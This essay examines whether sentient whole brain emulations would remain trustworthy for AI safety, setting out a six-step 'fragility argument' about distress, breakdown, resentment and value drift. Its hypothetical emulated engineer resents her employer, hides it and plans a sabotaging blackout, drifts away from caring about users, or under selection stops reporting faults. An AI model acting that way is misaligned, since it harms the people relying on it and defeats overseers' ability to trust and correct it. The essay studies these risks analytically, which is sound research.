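# Distress and Psychological Instability as a Threat to the Trustworthiness of Sentient Brain Emulations

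## What brain emulations are and why some people would trust them

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Science fiction has long called the idea "uploading", and since the 2000s a small number of neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers have treated it as an engineering project. Some of them are interested because of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The designers of an ordinary AI system must give it acceptable motives, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. An emulation would start with the values, attachments, fears and habits of the person whose brain it copies.

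This inherited motivation is the main reason anyone has for trusting an emulation, but it also raises the worry that a mind with human motives might have the human capacity to suffer, resent and break down. It would also live in conditions no human has known. According to the fragility argument, which has six steps, distress and instability would undermine the safety value of emulations. Because there is no emulation to examine, both the trust and the worry rest on argument, analogy with people, or stipulations about how the technology would work.

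### Scan, reconstruct, simulate

Most later work starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the process it describes, technicians would cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, destroying it, and image each slice finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. Software would then trace each cell's branches from slice to slice, locate the synapses and estimate how each component behaves, producing a database of one person's brain. Finally, a very large computer would run a model of all those components, with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

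Emulating a brain would not require understanding how it produces thought. The modellers would need the parts, the connections and the local rules by which each part changes state, and thought should then emerge as it does in the original. That hope depends on what the roadmap calls scale separation, the assumption that at some level of detail coarser than atoms, the finer details stop mattering to what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no such level. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most attendees guessed that the level lies somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell.

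The safety case depends on a distinction in the same report between simulating a brain and emulating it. A brain can be modelled as a system whose state x changes by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. Its output is a function of its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if it also changes by the same rule f, up to a relabelling of states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise and that the copy do something the original might well have done.

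Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between imitating and emulating a person with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Similarly, a good imitation shows how the person would talk about a bribe or a threat, but only a copy of the person's inner workings gives much reason to expect that it would act as the person would in a situation that nobody recorded.

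Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible achievements in a hierarchy:

| Level | Name | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D image of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined into a map of one brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain activity, such as waking or slow-wave sleep |
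| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the original's than like any other brain's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell emulation from original |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original would have had |
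| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The emulation is a continuation of the original person |

Trust becomes an issue at levels 5 and 6a, where an emulation has a particular person's character and work to do. Suffering requires level 6b. The roadmap does not examine levels 6a, 6b and 6c, and says it is not obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would lead to them. It does say that everything up to 6a needs no strong metaphysical assumptions, while 6b needs at least the assumption that different physical materials can support the same mental state. So someone could accept that an emulation would behave like a decent colleague and still doubt that it felt anything. This doubt only partly weakens the fragility argument. An emulation that felt nothing would not be in distress, but a faithful model of a despairing brain would act on the despair whether or not it felt it.

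Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop, later objected that its white paper was not a roadmap. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the AI safety research institute MIRI, he said the paper dealt almost exclusively with capturing the brain's structure and passed over system identification, the engineering term for working out the rules by which an unknown system turns inputs into outputs.

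### Where the work stands

That objection still holds, because we know much more about the structure of brains than about how they function. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete connectomes, or wiring diagrams, of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, and full ones for the adult fruit fly. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest for humans is a piece of similar size, in which people have fully checked 104 neurons. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The nearest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. The report also sets a minimum for calling a model an emulation, which includes a verified connectome, interacting chemical signalling systems, and connections that grow, weaken and disappear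 with experience. No existing model scores well on all of the report's criteria.

A wiring diagram leaves out much of what is needed to emulate a brain. The connectome of the worm *C. elegans* has been available for nearly four decades. Yet according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, the most advanced model of the worm, BAAIWorm, reproduces only basic movements, cannot learn and does not copy any individual worm.

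In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked and groomed itself under the control of a model with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses. It could not form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September the research institute HHMI Janelia, with help from Google, released a connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord that links brain to body. Within days hobbyists were posting videos of a simulated fly apparently playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those whose code Mineault could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. In some, the hobbyists had trained so many extra components around the connectome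 that the connectome hardly mattered. The map gives the number of synapses between two cells, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells.

A stranger experiment has more bearing on trust. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the lifelike gait was evidence of good training and of nothing about either animal. If developers were to fill the gaps in a human model in the same way, by training it until it behaved convincingly, its pleasant manner would be similarly weak evidence that it had anyone's motives. (This is my main hesitation about levels 5 and 6a as tests of trust: both lean heavily on behaviour.)

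Learning is the largest gap. According to the LessWrong memo, the second-to-second behaviour of neurons is fairly tractable, but the rules by which they change over hours and days are the critical uncertainty. Drugs, hormones, sleep and small genetic differences all affect those rules in living people. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble its original after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. Since the safety case depends on personality, an error there would do more damage than one in, say, motor control.

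The memo quotes Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, who guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars, and that a human one will come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. Schons says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Much more capable AI would shorten this, but the memo still expects the work to take around a year or more after such AI arrives, because preparing tissue and growing neurons in the laboratory cannot be sped up much.

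### The case for trusting an emulation

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes early-stage technologies, brought thirty researchers together near Oxford to discuss whether emulation could arrive in time to make AI safer. The attraction, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), is software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", meaning that its aims fit with human ones. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), which covers a follow-up meeting of about sixty people in Berkeley, repeats the claim in similar words, though the programme also included a talk on value drift in emulations.

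The argument for trusting emulations depends mostly on the idea that copying a mind is simpler than designing one. Developers of other AI systems must specify what they want, train for it and then check that the system learned that rather than something that looked like it in training. With an emulation, they would skip the specification and copy a mind that already cares about people. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) offers a reason to think human minds are worth copying. It argues that evolution shaped the brain so that people can learn from a society and take part in it, and that this put strong constraints on human behaviour. A detailed simulation of a human mind would aim to reproduce all its safety-relevant properties together, including sensible behaviour in unfamiliar situations and a grasp of what people mean rather than what they literally say.

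They add that human-like intelligence would be familiar and that people have experience dealing with it. I put more weight on this than on the argument from evolution.

Employers, courts and friends rely on a rough knowledge of what motivates people and how they behave when they are lying or afraid. Much of that knowledge should carry over to an emulation at level 5, but it was learned from people who have bodies, neighbours and one life each.

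Participants in the 2023 workshop also hoped that emulations would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Emulations might be easier to align than AGI, and could then work on aligning it or help people supervise it. The participants' report makes this strategy conditional on AGI not arriving very soon, on a concerted effort being able to speed up emulation, and on that effort not creating new risks or ethical problems. The first condition seems the least likely to hold. According to the LessWrong memo, AGI will probably come well before emulations, and each emulation would cost an estimated $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, far more than the person it copied would charge.

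A separate objection concerns the third condition. Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any project able to produce a true human emulation would have produced dangerous AI capabilities first, because AI developers could use partial knowledge of how the brain learns long before the emulation was complete. In the discussion, one respondent accepts this for projects that aim at full emulation but defends mapping the brain's wiring because it could reveal how innate drives such as compassion work. This dispute is about the side effects of research, which is a separate question from whether a finished emulation could be trusted.

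### What else a faithful copy would inherit

Advocates of the approach admit that a copy of a human would have human faults. In discussing whether humans are safe at all, Mineault and colleagues mention warfare, systematic bias, favouritism towards one's own group and frequent failure to cooperate across social boundaries. They write that naive copying would "reproduce both our strengths and weaknesses". The same reasoning applies to the desire for power, which they do not list, and to a disposition to mental illness.

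Choosing a better person to copy helps only to a point. Mineault and colleagues consider copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, and find that this raises hard questions about identity and values. They also point out that identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy exposed to different inputs might not turn out like the original. They prefer to reproduce particular beneficial properties of the brain without its known pitfalls. This is a reasonable plan for AI inspired by neuroscience, but it gives up the simplicity that made emulation attractive. To select among motives, developers must understand how the brain produces them, and emulation was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary. Mineault and colleagues also call steering detailed whole-brain models speculative.

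The LessWrong memo questions whether even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in the extremely unusual circumstances it would face, but does not develop the point. It also notes that researchers can inspect the internal states of language models much more easily than those of people. The Foresight workshop's report lists the mistreatment of conscious emulations among the field's ethical problems, alongside failed uploads and breaches of privacy, but it discusses AI safety under another heading and does not quite connect the two. If the fragility argument is right, mistreatment is also a safety problem, because a mind that suffers may become unreliable.

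## Distress, breakdown, resentment and value drift: four different ways to fail

A mind can suffer without going wrong, and it can go wrong without suffering. Take an engineer who reviews changes to the software that controls a city's electricity grid. She is careful, she reports her own mistakes, and her employer lets her approve most changes without a second signature. Suppose the company makes an accurate emulation of her and gives it her job. A year later, any of the following might be true of the emulation:

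| State | Definition | The emulated engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | A felt bad state such as pain, fear, loneliness or despair | She is lonely and frightened much of the time, and reviews the software as carefully as ever |
| Breakdown | A loss of normal mental function, such as psychosis, confusion or an inability to act, whether or not it feels bad | She believes that saboteurs are hiding messages in the code, and rejects sound changes because of it |
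| Resentment | A lasting hostile attitude towards someone held responsible for a wrong | She thinks clearly, blames the company for what it has done to her, and is waiting for a chance to ruin it with a blackout |
| Value drift | A gradual change in what a mind cares about, which may involve no distress | She is content, but now cares about elegant code and the company of other emulations, and hardly at all about the people who use the electricity |

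Of the four states, only distress has to feel bad. A person in a manic episode may feel wonderful while making ruinous decisions, which would count as breakdown (used here more loosely than the clinical definition of a mental disorder). The states can also contribute to one another. Months of loneliness might help bring on a delusion about saboteurs, which might then lead to hatred of the supposed saboteurs. But the four states damage different parts of trustworthiness, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

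### Trust and mere reliance

An emulation is trustworthy if it acts as those who rely on it have good reason to expect, even when it is unobserved or under strain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a trustworthy person must at least be competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. Having "good reason to expect" certain behavior also requires the emulation to be predictable. People would know an emulation mainly through its original and their general experience of human beings.

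Philosophers disagree about whether willingness is enough or whether the motive matters too. Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that it does. She imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. Customers may have to keep buying there, and may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Baier writes that in such a case "we can still rely where we no longer trust". For her, trusting someone means depending on their good will, and so accepting that they could do harm. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed but not betrayed if he had slept in one day.

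Russell Hardin's account of trust in *Internet Capital* (2004) requires less warmth. He calls trust "encapsulated interest", by which he means that you can trust someone who values an ongoing relationship with you enough to treat your interests as part of their own. He adds that it would be pointless to speak of trusting a person who acts at gunpoint. A company that can erase its emulated engineer at any time holds a similar threat over her, so it could not easily tell from her good behaviour alone whether she values the relationship or fears being erased.

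The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that is a problem for Hardin's account. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. An emulation could be reliable in a similar way, as long as behaving well served the emulation's own purposes. Other philosophers care less about motive. Katherine Hawley, whose theory the same entry discusses, thinks that a trustworthy person need only keep their commitments, for whatever reason.

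Safety depends on what the emulation does, so this dispute doesn't have to be settled to judge whether it is safe. But nobody can test the emulation in every situation, and an employer who monitors and constrains it past a certain point is no longer trusting it. When nobody is watching, its motives are the main evidence about what it will do, and an emulation that behaves well out of fear may stop once it is no longer afraid.

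Whether the engineer is trustworthy also depends on who is trusting her. In Baier's analysis, one person trusts another with some particular thing they value. The company trusts the engineer with its software, while the city's residents trust her with their electricity, mostly without knowing that she exists. If the company ordered her to conceal a fault, she could be trustworthy to the residents only by letting the company down. Doing so would not be a malfunction, because the company chose to copy a conscientious person.

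### What fails, and who would notice

When the engineer suffers but works faithfully, she remains competent, well-meaning and predictable. She approves and rejects the same changes her original would have, for the same reasons. There is a strong moral objection to leaving her in that state, however safe the grid is. Her distress might also be hard to see, because conscientious people often hide their troubles and nothing in her work would reveal them. But hidden distress is a safety problem only if it tends to cause another kind of failure, and the definition of distress doesn't settle whether it does.

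Psychosis destroys her competence. Her good will may be intact, because she believes she is protecting the city from sabotage. She also becomes unpredictable, since the original's record doesn't show what a delusion will lead her to do. This is probably the easiest failure to notice, because she would give strange explanations and block work that colleagues knew to be sound. It would be harder to notice if she reasoned well about everything except one fixed false belief, or if nobody could follow her work. Hardin points out that most people cannot fully judge the competence of their doctors and lawyers, and that students can often judge only how moving or entertaining a teacher is. Supervisors who could not check the engineer's reviews would have the same problem, and might mistake a calm manner for good judgement.

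Resentment is more dangerous because it doesn't impair her competence, only her good will towards the company. Her behaviour is still humanly intelligible, since people understand grudges, but anyone who predicts it from her original's years of loyal service will get it wrong. A lucid person who wants revenge has every reason to hide it, so the first clear sign might be the blackout. The damage is limited because resentment has a target. An engineer who hated the company might still refuse to harm the residents, and might leak the company's documents instead.

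Value drift is harder to classify. The engineer bears nobody any ill will and would say so sincerely. Yet she approves an elegant redesign that removes a hospital's clumsy backup circuit, because she no longer cares much about the hospital. She still has good will in the sense of friendliness, but she has stopped caring about what people entrusted to her. Baier gives a milder example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He is untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kindly he means it. With the engineer, the deeper loss is predictability, because people still base their expectations on the values she used to have. She would change so little from week to week that she might not notice it herself.

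### Resentment as a response to ill will

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) gives a reason to doubt that an emulation in enough pain would eventually resent whoever was running it. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will generally feel a kind and degree of resentment at the contempt that you don't feel at the accident. Strawson groups resentment with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings as "reactive attitudes". Mason's encyclopedia entry *Attitudes, Reactive* (2013) describes these as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show towards each other and themselves.

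If that is right, the engineer's resentment would depend less on how much her conditions hurt than on what she believed about the people responsible for them. Strawson notes that the injury sometimes consists mainly or entirely of the other person's attitude, as with deliberate rudeness or studied indifference. Even a comfortable emulation might resent an employer who never answered her messages. She might also be mistaking a technical delay for indifference.

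Strawson also discusses what softens or removes resentment. Some pleas are excuses, such as "He didn't know" or "They left him no alternative". If we accept them, we still see the offender as a responsible person, but we no longer think the injury expressed ill will. A company that could honestly say such things to its engineer might cause her distress without making an enemy of her. Other pleas, such as that he has been under great strain or is psychotic, give us reason to see the offender himself differently. We tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards a deranged person. We try to manage, treat or train him, and we may negotiate with him, but we cannot really reason with him.

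Breakdown and resentment therefore call for different responses. If the engineer is psychotic, the company should treat her and remove her control of the grid until she recovers. If she is resentful, she has a complaint, which may be justified, and the company can answer it by explaining itself or apologising. For Strawson, forgiving means accepting that the offender has repudiated the attitude behind the injury, and giving up the resentment. If the company treated a justified complaint as a software fault, it would show the same disregard she was complaining about.

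We make allowances for someone who "wasn't himself" under strain because, Strawson observes, we normally deal with him under normal stresses. That works for a colleague who has had a terrible month. But if an emulation's abnormal conditions were permanent, people would only ever see how it behaved under strain, and the original person's decency in ordinary life would offer little reassurance.

Strawson described himself as mostly stating commonplaces about ordinary relationships. These commonplaces are good grounds for distinguishing resentment from pain, but estimating how often resentment leads to misconduct requires evidence about people with grievances.

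### How values could drift with nobody suffering

Maria Avramidou, then a researcher at Oxford, gave the talk on value drift at the Foresight Institute's 2024 workshop. In Rao's summary, she accepts that a successful emulation would start with human values and is concerned with what happens to those values afterward. She uses the evolutionary concepts of natural selection and replicators, which are things that get copied, such as genes, to consider which entities selection would act on, which would benefit in the long run, and which would adapt as a result.

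Avramidou suggests that an entity's fitness determines who benefits from selection over the long term, while changes in behaviour and values depend on the environment. This is fairly hopeful, because people can shape the environment. She urges researchers to consider what incentives emulations might have to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans, and how humans could become secondary beneficiaries. Her framework does not predict how fast values would drift, or in what direction.

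Value drift could happen in two different ways. An emulated engineer's values might change as she learns, as anyone's might. Or the company might run a hundred copies of her for a month, keep the few that approve changes fastest, copy those, and repeat. After enough rounds, the typical engineer at work might care less about caution than the original did, even if no single copy had changed much and every copy had been happy throughout.

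*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, by the economist Robin Hanson, is about drift in whole cultures, meaning changes in their norms and in what they count as high status. Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds made in our image to have a very different natural rate of drift. But he expects everything in their world to move faster, with an economy that might double every few months, so their culture would change by any given amount sooner. Even if they drifted no more in a subjective century than people do in a century, the change could look very fast to the humans outside.

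Hanson thinks people should accept such change if it is roughly similar in style and degree to what biological humans would have gone through anyway. He also warns that humans who fear misalignment might control digital minds so strictly that they effectively enslave them, with bad results for humans if the minds later revolted. Trying to prevent value drift could therefore cause resentment, which would be worse for the grid than the drift.

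His argument for acceptance has some force as an answer to what sort of civilisation we should want, but less as an answer to whether an engineer whose values have drifted should stay in charge of a hospital's electricity. In a LessWrong discussion, *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one participant says that we usually endorse the way our values change. Another replies that this is mostly a tautology, because the person endorsing the change already has the new values. This second participant can easily imagine being horrified by a future self after hundreds of years of drift. The reply seems right about safety, because the engineer would approve of her own new values whether or not the residents had good reason to.

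### The fragility argument in six steps

With these distinctions, the fragility argument runs as follows:

1. An emulation's safety value rests on its acting as a decent, known person would.
2. A mind that keeps the motivation of such a person also keeps the capacity to suffer and break down.
3. The emulation would run in conditions in which no human has ever lived.
4. Those conditions would often cause distress, resentment or breakdown.
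5. A mind in such a state is less trustworthy in ways that matter for safety.
6. Nobody can prevent, notice or repair this without losing what made emulations attractive.

The conclusion is that emulations would be considerably less useful for safety than their inherited motivation suggests. The argument fails if any of its six steps is false.

The first step is limited to a "decent, known person" because copying a human guarantees very little. The forum post *3. Uploading* argues that uploads would not be aligned with humans or with each other, because humans are not aligned with other humans. If an emulation's safety came mainly from outside controls rather than from its character, its state of mind would matter much less. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) combines selection for character with outside controls. It proposes rigorously selecting the first person to upload, but also argues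 for uploading a team of AI safety researchers together in case one goes rogue. A team is good protection against one bad member, but much weaker protection if the same conditions push all its members towards breakdown at once.

The second step is a claim about how human motives work. If developers could remove the capacity for despair and leave the engineer's conscience as it was, the argument would fail at this step. The third step is closer to a stipulation about how companies would use the technology. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales, but allows that this may mean a human running as a computer program. By that definition, an emulation could go mad in its strange surroundings and still be a perfect emulation, if its original would have gone mad there too. If emulations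 lived much as people do, the record of decent people in responsible jobs would be a fair guide to their behavior.

The argument also needs the fourth step because unprecedented conditions are not necessarily harmful. Some might be pleasant, or might stop mattering after a while. Evidence about their effects can come only from people in circumstances that partly resemble an emulation's, and it deserves more weight the closer the resemblance.

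The suffering engineer shows that the conclusion does not follow directly from the fourth step. She can suffer, and conditions unlike anything a human has known cause her real distress, yet the grid is as safe as it was on her first day. To show that her suffering is a safety problem, one must also show that distress changes what people do in ways that reduce safety. An engineer who became slower and sadder would be less useful but not dangerous.

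A clear link between distress and misconduct would not be enough for the argument if the company could manage the distress. It might give the engineer rest and friends, notice the first signs of trouble, or restore an earlier saved state. The sixth step is that these remedies either fail or work only if she loses the motives that people trusted, or if her overseers understand and control minds so well that they no longer need a copied one. This is a strong claim, because people do manage to support colleagues under strain without changing who they are.

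The argument is easy to overrate because it needs all six steps to hold. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 53 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and a weaker version of the argument could survive if a step were partly true, for example if distress made emulations unreliable in a few kinds of work. Even if the conclusion is true, emulations could still be safer than other AI systems, since the conclusion compares them only with what their advocates hope for.

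Value drift does not appear in the fourth step because it does not require distress, resentment or breakdown. It threatens the first step directly, because an emulation that has drifted far enough no longer acts as the known person would, however comfortable it is. Improving an emulation's life would therefore not cure drift, and examples of drift are not evidence that suffering is dangerous. The two problems are connected in the sixth step. If a company dealt with distress by repeatedly keeping the copies that complained least, it would be selecting minds much as Avramidou describes. It might end up with engineers who never complained about anything and so failed to report faults in the grid.

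## Whether an emulation would inherit the human capacity to break down

Anyone who trusts an emulation because it has a decent person's motives has to consider what else came with them. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (2023), the philosopher Roman Krzanowski and the psychiatrist Jacob Krzanowski argue that a proneness to mental disorder would be part of the copy. They accept that this may seem obvious, but found that nobody had discussed it at length. Their argument has three premises:

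1. Whatever functions the mind has, the brain carries them out.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorder.
3. An emulation reproduces all the functions of the brain it copies.

They conclude that an emulation will be as prone to mental disorders as the original brain. They are considering emulations that reproduce at least an individual's character (level 5 and above on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale). They also assume a healthy original, since a copy of a disordered brain would be disordered too.

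Their definition of disorder comes from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It requires a clinically significant disturbance in someone's thinking, emotional regulation or behaviour that reflects a dysfunction in the processes underlying mental life. The World Health Organization's equivalent, the ICD-11, has nearly the same wording and adds that distress or impairment usually accompanies the disturbance. Because the definition requires dysfunction, an emulated engineer who is terrified that her employer will erase her may have no disorder if her employer really might do so. The argument is therefore about breakdown, although an emulation would presumably inherit ordinary fear and misery in the same way.

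### How much the argument proves

Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, as evidence that human brains are prone to disorder. It reports that 21 per cent of US adults experienced mental illness in 2020, and 5.6 per cent experienced serious mental illness. Among Americans aged 6 to 17, 16.5 per cent had a mental health disorder in 2016. In England, about one person in four has a mental health problem each year.

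Disorder is clearly common, but these figures don't give the chance that a particular emulation will break down. They include people who were already ill when the year began, whereas the argument starts from a healthy brain. They are also averages; the 21 per cent, for example, averages over American adults and the surroundings they live in. An emulation would have one person's brain and live in surroundings that no survey has sampled, so its chance of having a disorder in a given year could be well above or well below 21 per cent. Choosing the original carefully, for example by picking someone who has stayed well through bereavement and years of hard work, would lower the starting risk but not bring it to zero, and her record covers only the surroundings she has lived in.

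Krzanowski and Krzanowski use "propensity" to mean a natural tendency, and they allow that its causes may be social as well as biological. A tendency can exist without ever showing itself, just as a wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks. They conclude only that an emulation could break down, as a person could. This is enough for the second step of the fragility argument, but it leaves open whether an emulation's living conditions would often cause a breakdown.

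Supporters of emulation can hardly reject the premise that mental functions are brain functions, because if it were false, a copied brain might not have a mind. Some philosophers hold that thinking depends on the whole body. Eric Mandelbaum, who is sceptical of emulation for other reasons, considers this a minor obstacle in *Everything and More* (2022), since anyone able to copy a brain could also simulate senses, limbs and objects for it.

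The premise is more doubtful as an account of disorder. Krzanowski and Krzanowski use "mental disorder" and "brain disorder" interchangeably, but whether they are the same thing is disputed. In *Brain disorders reconsidered*, Jefferson (2024) replies to commentators on her book about that question, including on what counts as function and dysfunction. If some depression is a healthy brain's response to an unbearable life, a copy of that brain would inherit the disposition to respond that way, but whether it became depressed would depend on the life its operators gave it. The conclusion would still hold, but more of the risk would come from the emulation's surroundings and less from its brain.

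The word "functions" is a bigger problem, because a function is normally something a system does when it is working, and a disorder is a failure to work. A machine might replicate everything a brain is supposed to do without replicating the ways brains go wrong, just as a phone app can have all the functions of a pocket calculator but never fail because of a stuck button. The argument is stronger if it relies on Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation as a system that changes state by the same rule as the brain. If panic and delusion arise from that rule, a copy that follows it can panic and become deluded. But the copy will not have disorders that arise from something its makers left out, such as an infection or a failing blood supply.

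How fully an emulation inherits this capacity depends on its fidelity. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's. They expect a faithful copy of a dyslexic person to be dyslexic, because the aim is to match the original rather than to score well. By the same standard, a copy of someone prone to panic attacks should be prone to them too. Low fidelity might remove a weakness, but it could just as easily remove part of the conscience that made the original worth copying.

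### Faults that the makers add

Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention a second source of disorder but leave it aside. An emulation is an artefact, all artefacts have flaws, and some of those flaws might amount to mental disorders. They add that this would be true even of a machine with "ten nines" availability, which works 99.99999999 per cent of the time and is down for about three milliseconds a year. This source deserves more attention than they give it, because choosing a healthy person to emulate does not protect against it and psychiatrists' experience with human patients may be a poor guide to it.

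Much of what governs mood is missing from a map of the brain's wiring. Mandelbaum lists serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline, histamine and many neuropeptides, which act as neuromodulators, changing how neurons behave and affect one another. They can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or switch a whole circuit on or off. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. A wiring map also leaves out hormones such as testosterone and cortisol, which help to predict aggression. Mandelbaum quotes supporters of brain mapping who accept that drugs can rapidly bring on sleep, tranquillity, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring.

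Common antidepressants act on serotonin rather than on the connections between neurons. A model with every synapse right but the serotonin wrong might therefore have the engineer's memories but another person's moods, or moods that no person has. This is a strong objection to copying only the wiring, but Sandberg and Bostrom don't propose that. The makers could in principle add the chemistry, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still mostly omit neuromodulation and that the available sensors detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of signals involved. Nobody knows how much glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, matter to its function. Recordings of brain activity are also often compatible with more than one set of parameters, so two models could match the same recordings but behave differently under a strain that the recordings didn't cover.

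The scan and the arithmetic can introduce errors too. Manual checks on a map of a fruit fly larva's brain suggested that the process had missed some synapses. Linssen and Koene point out that similar omissions in a human scan could distort or erase memories, as in amnesia. The computer advances a running emulation in small time steps, and if these are too long, neurons start to fire in synchrony when they shouldn't. (Excessive synchrony is also a feature of epileptic seizures, though Linssen and Koene do not make the comparison.) Halving the step typically doubles the computation, so an operator has a financial reason to keep the steps long. Numerical precision involves the same trade-off. The usual default is 64 bits per number, but some neural models use eight or fewer.

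Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulation in cheaper and more expensive tiers. They suggest that the cheaper tiers could predispose people to mental disorders or create new disorders "not found in nature". They cite Krzanowski and Krzanowski for this, who did not pursue the point, so it remains a plausible conjecture.

They also mention that running an emulation for a long time at low fidelity might damage it. Learning is one way this could happen. Suppose a small error in modelling how experience adjusts the engineer's reaction to setbacks makes that reaction grow by 0.1 per cent a day. She would seem normal for weeks, but after a year of subjective time her reaction would be 1.001³⁶⁵, or about 1.44, times as strong as it should be. Living brains have processes that pull such quantities back towards their usual range, and these might stop the error from building up if the makers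 had modelled them correctly.

Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that even a perfect copy could diverge from its original, because he thinks noise in the brain is "wildly random", with occasional extreme fluctuations whose effects return at unpredictable intervals. His argument is philosophical, and he gives no measurements of how much such noise changes anyone's character. The original's brain has the same noise, and most people remain recognisable for decades, so noise alone is little reason to expect an accurate copy to break down. But it makes real faults harder to identify, because a sound copy would also diverge from its original.

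An emulation might also break down before it is finished. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers start with parameters averaged over thousands of scanned brains and adjust them by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, Emma's thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and it takes roughly another million years to become coherent. The story is deliberately stylised, and Emma is not a copy of any one person. But the makers of an individual emulation would probably also have to fit some parameters by trial and error, and a badly fitted model of a human brain could be in something like psychosis while they worked.

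### What fidelity tests could find

To catch such faults, Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests. Some would compare the network's activity with a real brain's on measures such as how often neurons fire, how their firing is correlated and how they respond to a stimulus. Others would examine the emulated person's memory, planning, attention, language and social understanding, and check for memories specific to the original person. Testers could also rerun the same mind, which is impossible with people, using shorter time steps or greater precision to see whether the results change.

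Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. No agreed set exists, and it isn't clear what scores would be good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating emulations. On their scale, a complete representation of a brain would have the full personality, keep learning for years and behave correctly in situations unlike those in the data. All of these are hard to check in a laboratory session.

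Breakdown is especially hard to test for because most of these tests measure what someone can do under ordinary conditions. A person who later becomes psychotic may do well on them while healthy. To confirm that the emulated engineer has the same breaking point as her original, the testers would have to know the original's breaking point, and no decent researcher would have driven her to it before the scan.

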